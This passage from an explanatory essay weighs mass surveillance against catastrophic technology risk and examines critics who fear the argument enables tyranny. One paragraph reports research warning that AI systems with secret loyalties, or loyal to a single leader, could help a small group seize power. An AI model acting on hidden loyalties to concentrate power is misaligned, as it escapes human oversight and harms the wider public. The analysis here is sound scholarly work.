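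AI chips certainly have many uses. It is less certain that nobody can pick out the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, because the evidence is mainly that people have looked for a method and failed to find one. The prediction of permanent tyranny is conjecture, but it becomes more plausible if, as Toner warns, dangerous systems need less and less computing power, because inspectors would then have to watch more and more people.

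Leaving AI uncontrolled could also lead to tyranny, because the company or government that developed the most powerful system might use it to seize power. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of bad lock-in as moderate both for their internationally agreed halt and for a world in which AI companies continue much as they do now.

### When a flawed system would still be worth having

Someone could accept that all these dangers are real and still want surveillance. If civilization would otherwise almost certainly be devastated, even a system that might lead to tyranny could be the better gamble. Bostrom replies in roughly this way. He calls a surveillance system kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks the risk of building one might be worth accepting. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because it could remove the need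 for a more reckless project in a crisis.

Governments act fast in a crisis. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, the law used to authorise the phone records programme, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But an existing system would give a frightened government more tools to use.

To decide whether surveillance would lower the total risk over, say, a century, we would need to estimate four numbers:

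- *R*, the chance of devastation without mass surveillance, after society has taken every milder precaution it reasonably can
- *e*, the share of that risk that surveillance would remove, allowing for missed plotters, countries that refuse to take part and any new attackers that repression creates
- *T*, the amount by which surveillance would raise the chance of irreversible tyranny or a catastrophe caused by the state
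- *w*, how bad that outcome would be compared with devastation

If we count the two outcomes separately, surveillance is worth having on these grounds when *R* × *e* is greater than *w* × *T*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that surveillance would remove 80 per cent of the risk of devastation but add 10 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If *R* is 90 per cent, surveillance removes 72 points of risk and adds 10, so it is worth having. If *R* is 5 per cent, it removes only 4 points and adds 10. It breaks even when *R* is 12.5 per cent. For someone who considers permanent tyranny three times as bad as devastation, perhaps because people could eventually recover from devastation, surveillance is worth having only if *R* is above 37.5 per cent.

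Nobody knows these numbers, but they help explain why people disagree. In the easy nukes story, the weapon already exists and no milder precaution works, so *R* is close to 100 per cent. A government deciding whether to build the system in advance has to allow that such a weapon may never appear, which could make *R* far smaller.

The cumulative risk of tyranny also grows the longer the system exists. At 0.5 per cent a year, it is about 5 per cent over a decade and 39 per cent over a century. Some people would therefore accept intensive surveillance only for a few especially dangerous decades, until defences catch up. They would still need a reliable way to make the government give up the system afterwards, even though the government could use it to watch anyone who tried to organize against it.

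## The objection that the argument serves authoritarian projects

A ruler who wants to watch everybody can use people's fear of a catastrophe to justify surveillance, even if it wouldn't prevent one. Some critics therefore object to the trilemma because of how governments could use it, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

### Why such a threat is easy to misuse

Suppose officials warn of a weapon that could kill four billion people, and ask for a new power that would lower the chance of its use by one in 10,000. On average that would save 400,000 lives, so almost any loss of liberty looks small in comparison. But nobody outside the government could tell a reduction that small from no reduction. Voters can judge police cameras meant to prevent burglaries by later counting the burglaries, but if the cameras are meant to prevent the end of civilization, a year without an attack might mean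 that they worked or that nobody was plotting one.

Secrecy makes this even harder to check. In the easy nukes story, the government can't explain its ban on nuclear physics without helping people build bombs. Bostrom notes that the ban's opponents might call a government dangerously unaccountable if it justifies draconian measures with secret information. The officials who gain the power would also judge how serious the danger is, using evidence that only they can see.

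Unlike a war or an epidemic, the emergency might also never end, because people can't un-invent a weapon. Bostrom says the world becomes permanently vulnerable if no protective technology is possible and civilization doesn't lose its technical ability. Even if somebody did develop a defence, the officials with emergency powers would keep them until they themselves agreed that it worked.

### The record of emergency powers

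Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make the best-known case that studying human extinction could cause harm in this way. Both worked in the field they criticize, and Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They argue that measures against a risk carry their own risks, which researchers who recommend the measures tend to neglect.

Cremer and Kemp worry most about what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. Laws meant to protect a political system in a crisis let leaders escape oversight by courts and parliaments, and temporary measures become permanent. Cremer and Kemp cite the end of the Roman Republic and the fall of Germany's Weimar Republic to the Nazis. Their more recent examples include the Patriot Act, which they say let the United States detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. They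 also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. The study is only suggestive, because severity is hard to measure and governments may use more powers when a disaster is already going badly.

Cremer and Kemp's most relevant example is nuclear weapons, which really could kill hundreds of millions of people. Because a war might start within minutes, the United States gave one person, the president, authority to launch a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. The nuclear threat also justified unprecedented secrecy in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which Cremer and Kemp think did little to stop the weapons from spreading.

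This example shows that a threat can weaken democratic control even when it is real and accurately described. However, it concerns one country, and the damage was mostly limited to military and intelligence matters. Americans kept voting presidents out of office throughout the Cold War. Other emergencies have ended, too. Governments used emergency powers more in 2020 than ever before, according to Cremer and Kemp, but most democracies later lifted their lockdowns.

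Cremer and Kemp also question whether surveillance would target the right people. They argue that the most likely creators of catastrophic technology are powerful states, arms industries and huge technology firms, which often also control the surveillance. The trilemma assumes that the technology has already spread to the public, so this is partly a disagreement about premise 2. If the danger comes mainly from a few large organizations, it makes more sense to inspect them than to monitor everyone else.

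Much of Cremer and Kemp's paper is about a broader view, the "techno-utopian approach", that a technologically advanced future with vast numbers of happy people would be enormously valuable. Bostrom has argued on these grounds that even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that future is worth more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp fear that this reasoning could make almost any action look justified. But the vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't depend on this view. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the people alive, which would be terrible whatever anyone thinks about future generations.

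Cremer and Kemp propose more democracy as the remedy. They want citizens' assemblies to discuss which risks to take, and ordinary people to approve policies before governments adopt them. They argue that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. More democracy might restrain an ambitious president, but a frightened public may also want harsh measures. Elected representatives passed the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. The assemblies would probably do most good if they met before a crisis, when members had time to hear objections.

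### Protecting humanity instead of a nation

Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem legitimate. Politicians have often done this on behalf of a nation. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a framework for doing so on behalf of humankind to address human-made dangers to civilization. He thought that treating such dangers as national security issues could make them worse.

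In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears with the same main title, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that changing what security protects would change how it works. Humanity has no parliament or army, so somebody has to decide what it needs and act for it. In practice that would probably be the states that are already strongest. Hobson and Corry warn of a "global security elite" that pursues its own interests in humanity's name, and point out that people have already committed a great deal of violence in the name of humanity and civilization.

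Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat from a risk. Someone driving a van with a bomb towards a station is a threat, and the emergency ends when the police stop the van. A student who owns laboratory equipment and might one day misuse it is a risk. No arrest removes that risk, because there will always be other students and other equipment. They fear that if governments respond to risks with the methods they use for threats, security measures will spread into more and more of life and never end.

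Preventing risks doesn't always require emergency powers. Fire regulations permanently control the conditions that make fires possible, and nobody needs to suspend the law to enforce them. The danger comes from combining a permanent task with powers designed for a short emergency. On that reading, screening DNA synthesis orders under an ordinary law is much less worrying than screening the same orders under emergency powers.

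Hobson and Corry's argument is conceptual, and they don't describe a government that has claimed such powers to save humanity. They present the abuse as a danger to consider and leave open whether a better kind of global security is possible.

### What Bostrom said and what people heard

Bostrom says that a vulnerable world would need far more policing and global governance for general protection, but he leaves open whether we live in one and whether such changes would be desirable overall. Hobson and Corry are therefore wrong to describe him as advocating extensive exceptional measures, and Cremer and Kemp are wrong to call extreme policing and widespread surveillance his "preferred solution". Bostrom describes several dangers of these changes, including despotism and enforced conformity, but doesn't weigh them against the benefits. He warns readers not to infer from this limited discussion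 that the arguments against surveillance are weak.

The power he has in mind is also narrow. On surveillance, his argument supports only the ability to very reliably suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, such as destroying a city. A government that wanted to ban strikes or criticism would need a different argument.

Still, one passage in his paper could be useful to an autocrat. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, the capacity to stabilize the world need not rely only on "fully legitimate means". He says that in theory it would be enough for a single superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He is describing what follows from one consideration alone, and he adds that legitimacy may be attractive for other reasons, but someone could quote the passage without that explanation.

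In the summary at the start of his paper, Bostrom writes that civilization would need worldwide surveillance to have a "general capacity" to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people. In the next item, he writes that more targeted measures could protect against some of these inventions. Cremer and Kemp omit the words "general capacity" when they quote the first of these items, which makes Bostrom seem to say that no other measure could deal with any such invention.

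However, Bostrom's own writing for the public has a similar gap. His paper ends by saying that fundamental changes in policing or global governance may be the only way to achieve "a general ability" to stabilize civilization. Cremer and Kemp quote the closing sentence of a 2021 magazine article, which says that such changes "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". That sentence is still hedged, but it doesn't mention that milder measures could deal with some of the dangers.

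Readers argued about this online after Cremer and Kemp released their paper. One called their treatment of Bostrom uncharitable, because they wrote as if he were recommending mass surveillance for the world as it is. A defender of the paper replied that whether people could use Bostrom's work to justify extreme actions depended on who read it and what they took from it, not on his intentions. He had published in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications at the top. "Turnkey totalitarianism" had been the main topic of his interviews, including one at TED and one with the podcaster Sam Harris, and the defender said that nobody had framed it there as one possible answer to a thought experiment.

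The first reader still thought Cremer and Kemp should have reported Bostrom's conditions and then argued that he took the dangers too lightly. Another participant suggested that authors who intend a paper as a philosophical exercise should say so clearly and leave out the policy advice. If they intend it to guide policy, the participant argued, a few sentences on the dangers of surveillance are far too little, and they should discuss the history of totalitarian states in detail.

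Bostrom's defenders and critics were mostly answering different questions. The defenders are right about what his paper claims. The critics are right that a warning in the middle of a long paper does little for people who hear only an interview, but they haven't shown that any official came to favour surveillance because of his argument. It is fair to criticise Bostrom for giving busy policymakers a summary they could act on while putting his refusal to endorse surveillance in a part of the paper they might not read.

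### Contact tracing in Singapore

Surveillance can be abused even if the people who introduce it aren't would-be dictators. In March 2020 the government of Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near one another. If someone caught COVID-19, health officials could find the people they had met. Ministers told the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing. By the end of the year, well over two thirds of residents were using the app or a small device that did the same job.

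In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. They didn't need a new law, because the Criminal Procedure Code already let them demand almost any information relevant to a case. The minister who had promised otherwise said he hadn't had that code in mind when he made the promise. The police had already used the power once, in a murder investigation.

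After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that let police use the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data could face a fine or up to two years in prison. The government closed the system in February 2023 and said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for some connected with a murder case.

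The promise failed because an old, general power also covered the new data, and the minister responsible apparently hadn't considered this. The new law gave people real protection, but it also confirmed a use of the data that the government had originally ruled out. A worldwide system of cameras would record evidence of nearly every crime, so the pressure to use it for ordinary policing would be much stronger. Bostrom counts lower crime among the system's benefits.

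On the other hand, Singapore did shut the system down. It helped that everyone could see the emergency fading. People knew how many patients were in hospital and how many neighbours had been vaccinated, so the government would have found it hard to claim that nothing had changed. With a hidden plot to release an engineered disease, the public would have no comparable way to judge whether the threat had passed.

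### Fewer people to say no

Mass surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and nearly twice as many informers. The High-tech Panopticon would need one officer for every 1,800 people if each person got one five-minute review a month, and better AI might make even those officers unnecessary.

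This matters because officials and soldiers can refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces, who had prepared to stop them, held back. The regime fell within months. An AI system that identifies organizers and directs drones would follow such orders unless somebody had designed it to refuse. In 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, an Oxford research organization, argued that AI could therefore help a small group seize power. They were particularly worried about AI systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and leaders with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

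Their last worry applies directly to the policing option in the trilemma. Keeping advanced AI from terrorists means giving it only to a few governments or companies, whose advantage nobody else could then check. The trilemma is about the danger from many weak actors, so considering only its three options makes it easy to overlook the danger from a few strong ones.

A restriction that soon expires is much less dangerous than a lasting one. Anthropic itself judged the danger when it chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. But Fasano and colleagues estimate that an open-weight model matched its cyber abilities about five months later, so the arrangement could not give anyone a lasting advantage. People who want a permanent monopoly on advanced AI would have to prevent others from catching up in this way.

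### Who has used the argument so far

No government appears to have publicly cited catastrophic misuse of AI as its reason for watching its whole population. Governments that built mass surveillance have usually cited more familiar dangers. China justified its intense surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism, and the United States began collecting phone records in bulk after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This suggests that rulers do not need the trilemma to justify mass surveillance, though a weapon that threatened everybody might help them justify it on a larger scale.

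AI companies have come closer to using the argument, but in milder ways. Since May 2025 Anthropic has used software that scans conversations with its most capable models for attempts to make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. This is surveillance justified by a possible catastrophe, though customers can go elsewhere and the scanning covers a narrow range of subjects. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Critics accused large companies of using fear to keep out competitors. Rivals could also obtain a licence, but the system might still work like a monopoly if only the richest companies could afford to qualify.

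Supporters of AI regulation complain, conversely, that their opponents describe ordinary safeguards as steps towards tyranny. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel said that the Antichrist, whom he imagines as a world ruler, would take power by talking constantly about existential risk and the need for regulation. Douthat replied that such a ruler might use the technologies Thiel was investing in. Thiel co-founded Palantir, whose data-analysis software many police forces and intelligence agencies use.

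That October, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that suited it. Anthropic had recently supported a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A company may well support a law partly out of self-interest, but this one gives the public more information about the danger, which makes it harder for a company or government to be the only judge of how serious it is. If people treat the law as equivalent to a camera around every neck, they will find it harder to distinguish rules that limit power from rules that concentrate it.

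### What follows from the risk of abuse

The possibility of abuse affects how far to trust a particular warning, but it doesn't make the trilemma false. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a cheap weapon of mass destruction exists. If it does, there is a 90 per cent chance that the government will announce it. If it doesn't, there is a 10 per cent chance that the government will announce one anyway, because it wants more power. Given an announcement, the chance that the weapon exists is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent. If the announcement instead comes from an independent body that is just as likely to announce a real weapon but raises a false alarm only 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance is about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why people can reasonably demand much better evidence when a warning comes from someone who would gain power by being believed.

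If the weapon is real, distrust is also dangerous, because people who don't believe the government may refuse even mild precautions. Governments that expect to need public trust in an emergency therefore have a reason to let outsiders check their claims beforehand. Outsiders can do this even when the evidence is secret. The oversight board that reviewed the NSA's phone records programme read classified documents and published a critical report.

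People who present the trilemma also have some responsibility for how they do it. They can state the conditions whenever they state the conclusion, including in interviews, and say what evidence would show that surveillance was unnecessary. It is also reasonable to ask whether they would profit from the surveillance or run the agency that conducted it.

Expiry dates can help, but only if lawmakers are willing to let a power lapse. The part of the Patriot Act that the government later used to collect phone records was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, and it lapsed in 2020. A stricter rule would end a power unless an independent body found new evidence that the danger remained.
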